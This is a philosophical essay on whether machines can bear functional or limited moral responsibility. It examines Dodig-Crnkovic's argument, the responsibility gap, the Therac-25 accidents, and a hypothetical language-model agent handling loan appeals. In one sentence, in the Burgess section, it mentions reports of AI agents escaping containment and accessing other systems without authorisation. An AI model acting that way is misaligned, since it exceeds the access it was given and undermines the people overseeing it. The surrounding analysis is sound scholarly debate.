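# Functional responsibility in artificial agents: can a machine be morally responsible to a limited degree?

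## What it means to call a person or a machine responsible

Moral responsibility is the relation between an agent and its conduct that makes praise or blame fitting. In most philosophy the agent has been a human being, but machines now make decisions that people once made, and some writers ask whether an artificial agent could also be morally responsible, at least in part. The computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic and her co-authors answer that it could. In their view, an artificial agent can bear functional responsibility, which people ascribe to it for its role in a system without claiming that it is conscious or has free will. Their answer is easier to judge after distinguishing the ordinary meanings of "responsible".

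Suppose a bank uses software to decide on small loans. The software turns down a woman who would have repaid, and she asks the bank who is responsible. The programmers trained the software on twenty years of decisions by the bank's loan officers, who had refused applicants from her part of town more often than those applicants' finances warranted. The Blog of the APA (2023), a site of the American Philosophical Association, describes two problems that affected her. A program can process only the kinds of data it has inputs for, so she cannot explain an odd year in her accounts to it as she might to a person. And much of the bias in computer systems comes from historical data that record biased human decisions.

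She may want to know what caused the refusal. The software, the officers' old decisions, the programmers who relied on those decisions and the manager who bought the system all contributed. We can call all of them causally responsible without judging any of them. People call the sun responsible for melting candle wax, but Loh (2019), in *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, treats that as a metaphor because the sun cannot answer for anything. A person can also cause something without being blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect.

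Or she may be asking whose job it was to get the decision right. This is task responsibility, which means having a job one is supposed to do, whether or not one could be blamed for failing at it. The software had the job of telling good risks from bad, and a loan officer may have had the job of reading complaints. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this sense, responsibility as a role or obligation, from the sense that implies eligibility for praise or blame. Few people would object to giving a machine task responsibility, but there is disagreement over whether anything moral comes with it.

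If she hires a lawyer, the question becomes who must compensate her. A bank can be legally liable even if all its employees behaved well, because a legislature may decide that whoever profits from a risky practice should pay for its accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing narrowly on who has to pay makes them overlook much of what else is useful in the idea of responsibility.

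Her complaint may also be moral, and moral responsibility can concern the past or the future. She may blame someone for the refusal, or want someone to take on the duty of checking the next thousand applications. An engineer who joined the bank last week has no share in the blame but may well have the whole duty of fixing the problem. Everyday sentences often don't specify which kind of responsibility is meant. Loh points out that "humans are responsible for climate change" can mean that they caused it or that they ought to do something about it.

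Loh sorts such questions by treating responsibility as a relation with five parts: who is responsible, for what, to which authority, towards whom, and under which norms. If a bank must answer to a court under the lending statutes for refusing an applicant a loan, she has a legal claim. If the authority is instead a loan officer's conscience and the norm is fairness, her claim about the same refusal is a moral one.

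### Character, reasons and blame

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that any complete theory of moral responsibility for something already done needs three conceptions of it. They are easiest to see if we imagine that a human officer turned the woman down. The refusal is attributable to him if it expresses his character or aims, as it would if he despised people from her part of town, but not if his finger slipped on the keyboard. He is answerable if she can ask him for his reasons and he can give them, and revise them when she produces a contract he had overlooked. He is accountable if he is open to blame, to a reprimand from his employer, or to her demand that he apologise and reopen the file.

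Smith (2012) rejects this division, replying that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her account, attributability without answerability is not responsibility, and accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others. Her test is whether it makes sense to demand a justification. Nobody can sensibly demand that a man justify his height, though one could ask for an explanation of it. The test is hard to apply to the bank's software. The program can print the factors that lowered the woman's score, but it is an open question whether that list justifies the refusal or merely explains it.

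### Three conditions for responsibility

Philosophers disagree about much of what moral responsibility requires, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, most analyses share at least three conditions. The person must be causally connected to the outcome, which usually means having some control over it. The person must also know, and be able to consider, the possible consequences of acting. Finally, the person must be free to choose.

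A person may be excused if one of these conditions is not met. A programmer who left the bank before the project began made no causal contribution. A manager may say that the vendor promised a system free of human prejudice and that he could not have known better; whether this excuses him depends on what he could reasonably have found out. Judges in several American states have been in a similar position with software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, a civil society organisation examined one such algorithm's scores for some 7,000 defendants and reported that they predicted reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. It also emerged that the judges had used the software in sentencing without fully understanding how it calculated the scores, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. Their lack of understanding matters more here than whether the organisation's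 findings were accurate.

Freedom is the most contested of the three. A clerk has an obvious excuse if the bank forbids overruling the software, but philosophers disagree about what freedom is when nobody is giving orders. One traditional answer is that a free agent is one who could have done otherwise. In Harry Frankfurt's 1969 counterexample, Jones decides on an action and carries it out, unaware that someone else stood ready to make him do it had he wavered. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own, though critics doubt that the example rules out every alternative. Computer scientists cause some confusion by calling a robot "autonomous" when it can carry out complex tasks for long periods without human intervention, since such a robot need not have any of the freedom that philosophers argue about.

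### Many hands: the Therac-25

Causal contribution becomes hard to assess when many people have a part in the outcome. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum listed it first among four barriers to accountability in computing. Another was the habit of blaming the computer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the four barriers for machine learning.

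The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six people, which contributed to the deaths of three. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and quickly corrected the entry. The screen showed that the machine was ready. She turned on the beam, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading far below the dose she had requested. Such stops were frequent and had never hurt anyone, so she pressed the key to proceed. By then the patient was getting up from the table to find help, but she could not see or hear him because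 the video monitor was off and the audio monitor was broken. He had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, and he died five months later.

Three weeks after this accident, a second patient at Tyler received a fatal overdose. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction at will. It occurred only when the operator edited the prescription quickly.

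One programmer had written the code over several years, with very little documentation. But an older model, the Therac-20, contained the same error, which did nothing worse there than blow fuses because independent hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left some of those safeguards out of the new machine and relied on software instead. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company excluded programming errors and, without justification, put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. According to Hager, the company's staff told him after the first Tyler accident that they knew of no earlier overdoses, although a clinic in Ontario had reported one the summer before. American rules at the time did not require hospitals to report such injuries. One operator testified that her instructors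 had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

Under the three conditions, nearly everyone involved has part of an excuse. The operators did not know. The programmer's mistake would have harmed nobody if the hardware safeguards had still been there, and the missing safeguards would have mattered less if the company had followed up the first reports. Leveson and Turner consider it a serious mistake to attribute an accident to a single cause, but they were trying to prevent the next accident, not to settle who deserved blame. Their account does not acquit the people involved, many of whom could have acted differently. Humans bear plenty of responsibility for the Therac-25 accidents, but it is hard to divide among them.

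Leveson and Turner also apply the word "responsibility" to software. They write that the Therac-25's software had more responsibility for maintaining safety than the software of the earlier machines, and that engineers should never give software sole responsibility for it. This is a plain case of task responsibility, and they criticize the people who assigned the task.

### The responsibility gap

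The Therac-25's program did not change as it ran, so someone could read the code, find the error and correct it. That is why it makes sense to ask who should have done so. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that no one can do this with machines that learn while they work, and that these machines cause harms for which no person can justly be held responsible.

He argues that responsibility requires control, so a person is responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine hands control to the operator by stating in the manual what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible as long as the machine behaves as described. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, unless the candle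 exploded, in which case its maker is to blame.

Suppose a vehicle on Mars learns from experience. It films the ground it crosses, stores each image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to steer when it meets similar ground. If it drives into a hole, the operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle acted on information it gathered after landing. Matthias gives a similar example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Such systems learn by trial and error where they work, so errors are part of their normal operation and the designer has to permit them. The more such a machine learns from its surroundings, the less its maker can predict or control what it does.

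The responsibility gap is the class of cases in which a machine does harm and nobody had enough control over its behaviour to take responsibility for it. Giving up learning machines would close the gap, but Matthias thinks this is unrealistic because the tasks people want done are too complicated for programs with fixed rules. He attributes the errors to the machine rather than to its designer or operator, but he does not say that anyone should blame the machine. He concludes only that moral practice and the law must find a way to deal with such cases.

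The size of the responsibility gap depends on what people must have controlled to be responsible. Matthias allows in a footnote that a lift maker might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warning of their dangers, but he sets this aside as a different point. It seems an important one, because a company that cannot predict a particular error can still know that errors of that type will occur, and people do answer for risks they knowingly run. Matthias replies that statistics about how often lifts go wrong are no guarantee against any one failure. That is true, but someone still decided to install the lift knowing that it could fail. His argument is strongest for kinds of harm that nobody could have foreseen. He also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, although a statute can make a manufacturer pay whether or not it had control, without making it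 fair to blame the manufacturer.

The bank's software could create either problem, depending on how it learns. If it was trained once, on the old officers' files, the woman faces a problem of many hands. If it keeps adjusting itself each month to new repayments, and begins to refuse people like her because of a pattern that nobody put there or could have expected, there may be a responsibility gap.

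Two schools disagree about whether a machine can be morally responsible. On the classical approach, only agents who have suitable mental states and are fit targets of praise and blame can be morally responsible, and its defenders generally doubt that any machine qualifies. On the pragmatic approach, which Dodig-Crnkovic and her co-authors take, people ascribe responsibility because doing so regulates behaviour, so some artifacts can have it to some degree.

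## The argument that a machine can be morally responsible for its task

Dodig-Crnkovic and Persson (2008), in *Sharing Moral Responsibility with Robots*, claimed that if a system does a job intelligently, learns from experience and makes its own decisions, people have reason to call it responsible for the job. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü (2012), in *Robots: Ethical by Design*, developed this idea and joined it to a proposal about how engineers should build robots. We can set out the argument in steps:

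1. Moral responsibility is a social mechanism for regulating behaviour. It encourages what people consider good and discourages what they consider bad.
2. The mechanism has a point for any agent that can perform a task and assess the outcome.
3. Some artifacts can do both.
4. Responsibility for a task with moral consequences is moral responsibility.

If this argument is right, some artifacts have moral responsibility, which Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü call functional or artifactual responsibility. They add that it is very limited by human standards, comes in degrees, and does not reduce the responsibility of designers, manufacturers and users.

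The argument seems to apply to the bank's loan software. The software has a job, it can compare its predictions with later repayments, and its mistakes hurt people. So it would have some moral responsibility for how it treats applicants.

Many philosophers reject the first premise, but the argument has difficulties even if we accept that premise. One difficulty is how the premises fit together. When Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü say which agents responsibility makes sense for, they are already talking about moral responsibility. If we read the premises that way, the first three are enough and the fourth is redundant. But then a machine that weighs parcels and checks its own readings would be a candidate for moral responsibility, which is hard to believe. The fourth premise is meant to pick out the jobs that matter morally.

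### Performing a task and assessing the outcome

A thermostat in an incubator for premature babies heats the air, measures the temperature and corrects it, and a baby's life may depend on this. The thermostat performs a task with moral consequences and, in a weak sense of "assess", assesses the outcome, yet nobody thinks it is morally responsible for the baby. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü would presumably agree, since the systems they have in mind learn and make decisions.

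They need a stronger sense of "assess", and two passages they quote suggest one. In the first, Colin Allen and two co-authors describe machines intelligent enough to assess how their actions affect sentient beings and to act accordingly. In the second, Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach observe that falling trees cause harm too, but that artificial agents may be able to monitor and regulate the harms they cause. On this reading, an agent assesses an outcome only if it can tell whether the outcome was good or bad for the people affected and can adjust what it does next.

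This makes the second premise more plausible and the third harder to establish. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü's group had built a robot that took spoken commands, answered aloud and identified objects through a camera above its gripper. Such a robot might check whether it had put a part in the right place, but nothing in their description suggests that it could weigh the harm of dropping the part on someone's foot. They accept that people then used robots mostly as automatic tools without ethical capabilities. They expected machines to acquire ethical competence gradually, so their third premise, in the stronger sense, was largely a prediction.

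The loan software falls short because it gets repayment data only for people it lends to. If it refuses a woman who would have repaid, nothing in its later data reveals the mistake. It can detect loans it should not have made, but not the mistaken refusal that she has a moral complaint about.

Language models have made the third premise easier to defend than it was in 2012. A model can read a refusal letter, compare it with the bank's rules on fair treatment, point out what is wrong and draft a better one. This is much closer to what the argument needs than a camera checking the position of a part. It may still not amount to assessing a harm, because the model may only be producing the kind of text people write when they assess harms.

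### From a task to a moral responsibility

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, whose wording varies. Dodig-Crnkovic and Persson wrote that responsibility for a task with moral consequences "could be seen as moral responsibility". Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü wrote that functional moral responsibility should accompany such responsibility. These claims differ because, if responsibility for such a task is already moral responsibility, nothing further should accompany it.

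In a footnote, Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü specify which type of responsibility they want to ascribe to robots. They take it from the philosopher Michael Davis (2010), in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, who distinguishes nine senses of the word:

| Sense | Davis's illustration | More or less factual, according to Davis? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple causation | Hurricane Katrina was responsible for the flooding in New Orleans | Yes |
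| Faulty causation | He is responsible because he acted carelessly | No |
| Good causation | She is responsible for our success and deserves the credit | No |
| Competency | She is a responsible person, as opposed to a careless one | Yes |
| Power | Your skill gives you a responsibility | Yes |
| Office | She is the person in charge | Yes |
| Domain of tasks | These are the things she is supposed to do | Yes |
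| Liability | You should pay, because you are responsible for what happened | No |
| Accountability | You should explain, because you are responsible for what happened | No |

Davis's labels don't quite match Shoemaker's. Davis uses "accountability" for a duty to give an account, which is close to Shoemaker's answerability. His "liability" covers accepting blame and apologising as well as paying, so it is close to Shoemaker's accountability.

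Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü use "responsibility" to mean a domain of tasks. Davis counts this as a factual sense, and we can usually learn what someone's tasks are from her job. He thinks that technology does not threaten responsibility in any factual sense. When people worry that technology makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible, they are worried about liability and accountability. Davis also warns against using the word "responsibility" without distinguishing its many senses.

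A critic can object that the fourth premise fails to do this. One could argue that the loan software is morally responsible for screening applicants because it is responsible for screening them and the screening matters morally. By the same reasoning, a sprinkler is morally responsible for putting out fires, because it is responsible for putting them out and doing so matters morally. Hardly anyone would accept the argument about the sprinkler. Both arguments equivocate, using "moral" first to describe the effects of a job and then to describe the standing of whoever or whatever does it.

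For people too, having a task is neither necessary nor sufficient for being morally responsible. A lifeguard who faints from an undetected illness still has the job of watching the swimmers, but it would be wrong to blame her if one of them drowned. In an example from Davis, a passer-by with no such job knowingly doesn't save a drowning child, though she easily could, and we blame her for the death.

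*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* takes an even stricter position. It holds that only a moral agent can properly bear moral responsibility, and that robots cannot be moral agents because, as products of engineering, they lack the relevant sort of autonomy. If so, giving a robot a task, however important, could not make it morally responsible.

#### A reply from Davis

The best reply to the charge of equivocation comes from Davis's own paper. Davis denies that "responsibility" has a special moral sense beyond the nine. John Ladd defined moral responsibility as, roughly, the concern of people for people. Davis answers that, insofar as this concern is responsibility at all, it defines a domain of tasks that morality requires or recommends. When we say that a mother has a moral responsibility to feed her child, we mean that feeding the child is a task morality requires of her.

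Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü could say the same about the loan software. It is supposed to judge applicants fairly, and morality requires that they be judged fairly, so the software has a moral responsibility to judge them fairly. This fits a definition that Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü borrow from software engineering, on which moral responsibility may be "the obligation to behave in accordance with an accepted ethical code". "Responsibility" then keeps the same meaning throughout the argument, namely a domain of tasks.

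I think this answers the charge but also narrows the conclusion. If the software has a moral responsibility to judge applicants fairly, then it should judge them fairly. It doesn't follow that the software is morally responsible for having judged the woman unfairly, in the sense that would make it fair to blame it.

Davis's paper also gives some support to the more ambitious claim. He lists rationality alongside the usual conditions of causation, knowledge and freedom, but he thinks all four strengthen or weaken the case for responsibility and none is strictly necessary. He imagines driving carefully and hitting a cat that runs out from between parked cars. He had no choice and could not have known the cat was there, but he thinks he should stop and see what he can do, because he is in some sense responsible for its death. When his four-year-old son broke a promise, Davis spoke to him as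 he would to someone who was morally responsible, without supposing that he had an adult's competence, and the boy responded with an excuse, an apology or some other way of making up for it.

If responsibility can be partial in this way, a machine that meets some of the conditions might have a little of it. But the examples support the case for machines less than they seem to. The driver in the cat case is a competent adult who can recognise that he owes something, and the boy could reply when his father criticised him. Davis says that criticising a young child for breaking a promise is blaming him, but criticising a dog is not. Yet he trusted his ten-year-old dog more than his son on matters of safety. So a dog can be better than a child at something that matters morally and still be a worse candidate for moral responsibility. This counts against the fourth premise as it stands, because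 the premise is only about the task. The boy seems to differ from the dog in that he can answer for what he did.

Davis also gives the example of Provetie, a dog that a court in Leiden tried in 1595. The dog had nipped a child's hand while taking meat from it, and the child died after the wound became infected. Nobody claimed that the dog had intended or foreseen the death, but the court convicted it and had it publicly hanged. Davis uses the case to show how far the law can stretch responsibility, but he does not recommend the practice. He suspects that a criminal trial was the easiest way to deal with an unusual case.

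#### Whose obligation is it?

Treating moral responsibility as a domain of tasks has a further problem. A sprinkler is supposed to put out fires because someone designed it to, whereas a mother is supposed to feed her child because she has an obligation to. The obligation in the sprinkler's case belongs to the landlord, who installs sprinklers to meet it. A critic can say that the bank likewise owes its applicants fair treatment, and that the software is one of the means by which the bank meets or fails to meet that obligation.

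To answer this, Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü would have to show that the obligation applies to the software as well as to the bank. I think the most promising way is to require that the agent can take the obligation into account when it decides what to do. An incubator thermostat cannot do this. A much better candidate is a system that discovers that a refusal breaks a fairness rule, works out what the rule requires in a case its designers did not foresee, and changes its decision for that reason. The fourth premise would then be that a task with moral consequences brings moral responsibility for any agent that can recognise its moral obligations in the task and act on them. This premise is more plausible, but it covers fewer machines. It also reopens the dispute with the classical approach, whose defenders will say that a machine can process a rule without recognising an obligation.

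### What agents "should have"

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü also write that agents with morally significant behaviour "should have moral responsibility", which for a robot may only be functional responsibility. Here "should" could express an expectation about what these agents are like, as in "the train should have arrived by now", or a requirement on how to build them, as in "a balcony should have a railing".

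If the sentence is a description, it means that any agent whose behaviour matters morally has moral responsibility. The loan software would then have it already, even if its programmers never considered ethics. The conclusion follows easily on this reading, but too little difference remains between the software and the incubator thermostat. It is also hard to see why anyone would need to design moral responsibility into a machine.

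The context favours the other reading, since the sentence comes in a passage about requirements for robots, straight after a remark about meeting safety requirements through construction and self-regulation. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü then compare functional responsibility with human "competence", which suggests that they see it as an ability engineers could build. The title of an earlier conference paper, Çürüklü, Dodig-Crnkovic and Akan's *Towards Industrial Robots with Human-like Moral Responsibilities* (2010), also shows this aim, though by 2012 Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü were stressing how far functional responsibility falls short of the human kind.

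If the sentence states a requirement, it doesn't show that any machine is morally responsible, just as a rule that balconies should have railings doesn't show that any balcony has one. The argument then supports the conclusion that machines whose behaviour matters morally ought to have functional responsibility if engineers can build it into them. Someone who thinks engineers can't do this could accept the same requirement and conclude that robots that make morally serious decisions should be banned, which is not what Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü want.

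The pragmatic approach offers a way to bring the two readings together. On this approach, people assign responsibility to agents, much as a company assigns offices to its staff. If people ought to assign some responsibility to a machine, and do so, then the machine has it, so assigning the responsibility turns "should have" into "has". This works for offices and tasks. A company can make someone its safety officer by appointing her, but the appointment doesn't make her good at the job. Functional responsibility is supposed to involve an ability, and assigning a machine the job of treating people fairly is pointless unless the machine can do it.

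### The later versions of the claim

*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, a 2024 preprint by Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, restates the view that *Robots: Ethical by Design* presented twelve years earlier. The three authors write that when people delegate tasks to AI, the AI "inherits responsibility for outcomes". In their account, humans are responsible for designing, overseeing and updating a system's ethical features, and the AI is responsible for "the ethical execution of tasks". The people who assign and monitor these roles keep ultimate responsibility. The version published in the *Journal of Bioethical Inquiry* in 2025 makes the same claims in nearly the same words.

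Responsibility for outcomes is more than responsibility for carrying out a task ethically. A nurse who gives the right drug in the right way has carried out her task ethically even if the patient has a reaction no one could have predicted. It is unclear which kind of responsibility Dodig-Crnkovic and her colleagues mean to assign to machines.

They still describe it in moral terms. In their abstract, moral responsibility is a role distributed among human and artificial agents. They also write that systems designed to follow ethical principles might be seen as having "a form of moral agency", meaning that the systems fill a role society has assigned them, without free will, consciousness or intentions. But they open with a quotation from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, who writes that AI applications are obviously not responsible and that the socio-technical system around them must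 be. They say their view does not contradict hers. This can be true only if the responsibility they ascribe to AI is of a different kind from the responsibility she says it lacks.

*Should AI and Humans Share Responsibility?*, Mälardalen University's account of its researchers' article, does treat AI responsibility as different in kind from moral responsibility. The university defines it as responsibility for performing assigned tasks in a controlled and transparent way, which "does not imply moral or legal responsibility". Yet the page opens by saying that AI systems must share the burden of accountability. This is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer if accountability means being open to blame or sanction, though perhaps the university only means that a system should keep records that people can inspect.

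A university's summary for the public is weak evidence of what the researchers think. Better evidence is Dodig-Crnkovic's *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. She says that responsibility has causal, moral, legal and functional domains, then lists causal, legal and functional responsibility separately. She writes that autonomous systems carry responsibilities based on their tasks but "lack moral agency", and later that they "remain non-moral agents". In her view, ultimate moral and legal responsibility must stay with people and institutions. She also attributes to the 2025 article the view that such systems have roles but are not moral agents in the human sense.

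Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü said from the start that functional responsibility was very limited compared with the human kind, so denying that machines are moral agents "in the human sense" could be a clarification of their view. But the 2026 preprint goes further. It treats functional responsibility as separate from moral responsibility, rather than as a limited form of it as in 2012, and attributes only the functional kind to machines. This gives up the fourth premise. Although the university's page suggests otherwise, the 2025 article keeps that premise, because it still treats the machine's role as a share of moral responsibility.

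The weaker thesis is that machines have jobs with moral consequences, and that people should design, document and check how machines do them. It is much easier to defend, and a defender of the classical approach can accept all of it. Leveson and Turner already used "responsibility" in this way for the Therac-25's software. But of the two theses, only the 2012 one answers whether a machine can be morally responsible to a limited degree, so it is still the one to test.

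### A language-model agent at the bank

It isn't always obvious which thing has a task. Suppose the bank now uses a language-model agent to handle appeals. A loan officer asks it to review last week's refusals, reopen any case where the applicant has sent new documents, and write to everyone else. Within the agent, a language model run by an outside company reads text and suggests what to do. The bank's own program, often called a wrapper, sends requests to the model and carries out its suggestions. The wrapper can also use tools: a document store, a credit-record service and an email system.

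Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, gives a method for working out what each part has undertaken to do. He wrote after reports that AI agents had escaped containment and accessed other systems without authorisation. His concern is causal and legal responsibility. The method comes from promise theory, which treats any independent actor as an agent and any signal of what it will do as a promise. No agent can make promises on behalf of another. An agent can refuse what it receives, so it is responsible for accepting it and for what it does next. Burgess calls this the downstream principle, and gives the example of a person throwing a ball, who cannot decide whether the other player will catch it.

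Applied to the bank, his analysis comes out roughly as follows:

| Part | What it has undertaken to do | Its share of causal responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer (the user) | Use the agent within the terms she accepted | Choosing to use the whole chain of services |
| Wrapper | Tell the model the aim, the available tools and the current facts; decide whether to carry out the model's suggestions; check what the tools return | Acting on a bad suggestion or accepting a wrong result |
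| Language model | Reply to each request with text or instructions for a tool, without memory of earlier requests | Accepting the request and responding to it |
| Tools | Provide the service they advertise, as well as they can, to those with permission | Allowing access, and failing to provide what they advertised |

Burgess gives ultimate responsibility for the agent to its owner, which here is the bank.

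Now suppose the woman has sent in a contract that would have changed the decision. The wrapper requests her credit record, and the service returns the record of another woman with the same name, who once defaulted on a debt. The model reads the record and recommends a second refusal, which the wrapper emails to her. The credit service failed to provide what it advertised. But the wrapper could have compared the two women's dates of birth, and Burgess holds that it is responsible for rejecting false results from its tools. On his analysis, the model's bad recommendation does not excuse the wrapper either, because the wrapper chose to act on it.

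This is a problem for the second premise of Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü's argument, which concerns an agent that can both perform a task and assess its outcome. The model can judge whether a letter is fair, but it relies on the wrapper to send or withhold the letter, and a wrapper made of ordinary code cannot judge fairness. Only the two together meet the condition. If anything here has functional responsibility for the appeals, it is the combination of model, wrapper and tools. Several companies may own parts of this combination, and it changes whenever one of them updates its part.

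Fair treatment of the woman is also missing from the table, since none of the parts has undertaken it. The bank could change that by instructing the agent to check every refusal for unfairness and hold back any letter that fails the check. Fair treatment would then be one of the agent's tasks, and the agent would have some ability to act on it. This is about the strongest case currently available for the fourth premise. A critic would still say that the bank owed the woman fair treatment all along and has now found a better way to provide it.

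An agent's promise to do a task, in Burgess's sense of "promise", is not enough to make it morally responsible for the task. Burgess says that a door handle promises to open a door through its shape and position, and nobody would infer that the handle has moral duties. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* offers a stricter notion of undertaking a task. Its definition of responsible autonomy requires that an agent be known to have the capacity for the task and be free to accept or reject it. The old loan software fails this test because it scored whatever application it received. A language model comes closer because it can decline a request, although its developers largely decide through training which requests it will decline. But freedom to refuse can't be necessary for every moral responsibility, since many people think that children have duties to their parents even though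 they did not choose them.

The downstream principle also has a weakness. It suits parties who choose to exchange services, but the woman was not one of them. She is further downstream than anyone else, and she had no power to reject the refusal. Burgess partly allows for this by making the wrapper responsible for cleaning up any mess that involves third parties, and by saying that negligence in offering or accepting a service might shift the balance of blame. He can also imagine people treating AI agents first as artifacts, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals.

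## Responsibility as a way of regulating behaviour

Suppose a human loan officer at the bank keeps refusing people from one part of town. The bank has a rule against this, and it has made him responsible for small loans. An auditor finds from his files that he has broken the rule. His manager reprimands him, and from the next month he judges applicants by their finances. This is a loop in which people set a norm, assign responsibility to an agent, assess its conduct and respond, and the agent then changes its behaviour. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü see moral responsibility as this kind of mechanism. They think its main purpose is to secure good behaviour in future, and that finding someone to blame matters less.

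The loop doesn't require free will or consciousness, so it seems open to machines. The bank could assign appeals to its language-model agent, check the agent's letters every month and correct it when it treats someone unfairly. But the officer changes because he understands the reprimand, or at least because he dislikes it, whereas the old loan software contributes nothing to its own improvement, and programmers have to rewrite it when the auditor finds fault. Anyone who holds the regulatory view has to say whether this difference matters, since even a blocked drain works better after someone inspects and clears it.

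### Moral influence

The idea is much older than robotics. The philosopher Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, built a theory on it in *Problems of Ethics* (published in German in 1930). He regarded punishment as a form of education that gives people a motive not to repeat an act. On this view, the person responsible for a theft is the one who needs to be given that motive. The thief's great-grandparents may have helped to make him what he is, but they don't count as responsible because nobody can influence them now.

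J. J. C. Smart defended a similar theory in 1961. He imagined a schoolboy, Tommy, who has not done his homework. If Tommy is lazy, a threat may get him to work. If he cannot understand the subject, threats are useless and it makes no sense to blame him. Smart and Schlick both wanted to show that people could still hold one another responsible even if every human action had a cause.

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü rely on Daniel Dennett and P. F. Strawson, who, they write, suggest understanding moral responsibility as a role defined by a group's pragmatic norms. For Dennett's view they cite *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973). They also credit him with the view that responsibility is a rational and socially efficient policy that natural selection produced within cooperative systems.

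*Mechanism and Responsibility* is mainly about how behaviour can be explained, rather than how responsibility regulates it. It opens, as the commentary *Tropism and Equivocation* notes, with the remark that mechanism "is here to stay", whereas determinism and its denial go in and out of fashion. The paper addresses the worry that if science can explain behaviour mechanically, in terms of nerves and muscles, then beliefs and intentions no longer explain anything people do, and nobody is responsible. Dennett answers that people can also explain and predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and aims, which he calls taking the intentional stance, and that this can work even if the thing is a mechanism. This helps the case for treating a machine as an agent, but it is a claim about explanation, and a chess player can take the intentional stance towards her computer without holding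 it responsible for anything.

Dennett's 1976 essay *Conditions of Personhood* describes something closer to a social role. It lists several themes in what philosophers have written about persons. One is that treating something as a person is partly what makes it a person. Another is that the thing must be able to reciprocate, so a group cannot make something a person just by treating it as one.

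Dennett argued for responsibility as a policy mostly in later books, *Elbow Room* (1984) and *Freedom Evolves* (2003). *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) summarises the argument. Dennett asks what people gain by holding one another responsible, and takes punishment as the clearest case. He argues that most people are rational enough for threats to deter them, and that threats are needed because few people would behave well without them. Nobody can work out how much of a person's character is their own doing, so people hold one another responsible anyway, within limits, and this leads them to behave more responsibly.

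Dennett's later books support the regulatory view, though Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü look for that support elsewhere in his work. Even in those books, he has in mind agents who want the benefits of living among others who cooperate. People who stay in what he calls the "moral agents club" enjoy these benefits and so have a reason to fear expulsion, but a machine that wants none of them has no such reason.

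### Strawson's objection to usefulness

Strawson's support for treating responsibility as a way of regulating behaviour is less straightforward. *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) describes a dispute between an "optimist" and a "pessimist". The optimist thinks that determinism is no threat to blame and punishment, because these practices regulate behaviour in socially desirable ways whether or not determinism is true. The pessimist objects that their usefulness is "not even the right sort of basis" for them. Strawson agrees with the pessimist that the optimist has left something out.

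According to Strawson, the optimist omits the feelings people have towards one another as participants in relationships. He calls these feelings reactive attitudes, and his examples include gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt feelings. If a man treads on a woman's hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt. She will resent him only if he did it out of contempt, and she does not resent him in order to change his behaviour.

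Strawson contrasts this with an objective attitude, which people take when they see someone as a thing to manage, treat or train. They take it towards a person with a severe delusion, for example, and to that extent stop holding him responsible.

The Open University's guide to the essay describes Strawson's aim as giving the optimist something more to say, including a concession to the pessimist. Strawson objected that the optimist treats blame as only a tool for producing useful effects, when it also expresses how people feel about the way others treat them. He never denied that blame has those effects.

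Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü can still draw on Strawson, because he looks for responsibility in how people treat one another and doesn't make it depend on a discovery about free will. But someone who asks only how to make a robot behave better is taking the objective attitude towards it. On Strawson's account, this is how people treat those they exempt from responsibility. His essay therefore gives a reason to think that regulating robots is a different activity from holding them responsible, and it doesn't show that robots can have responsibility.

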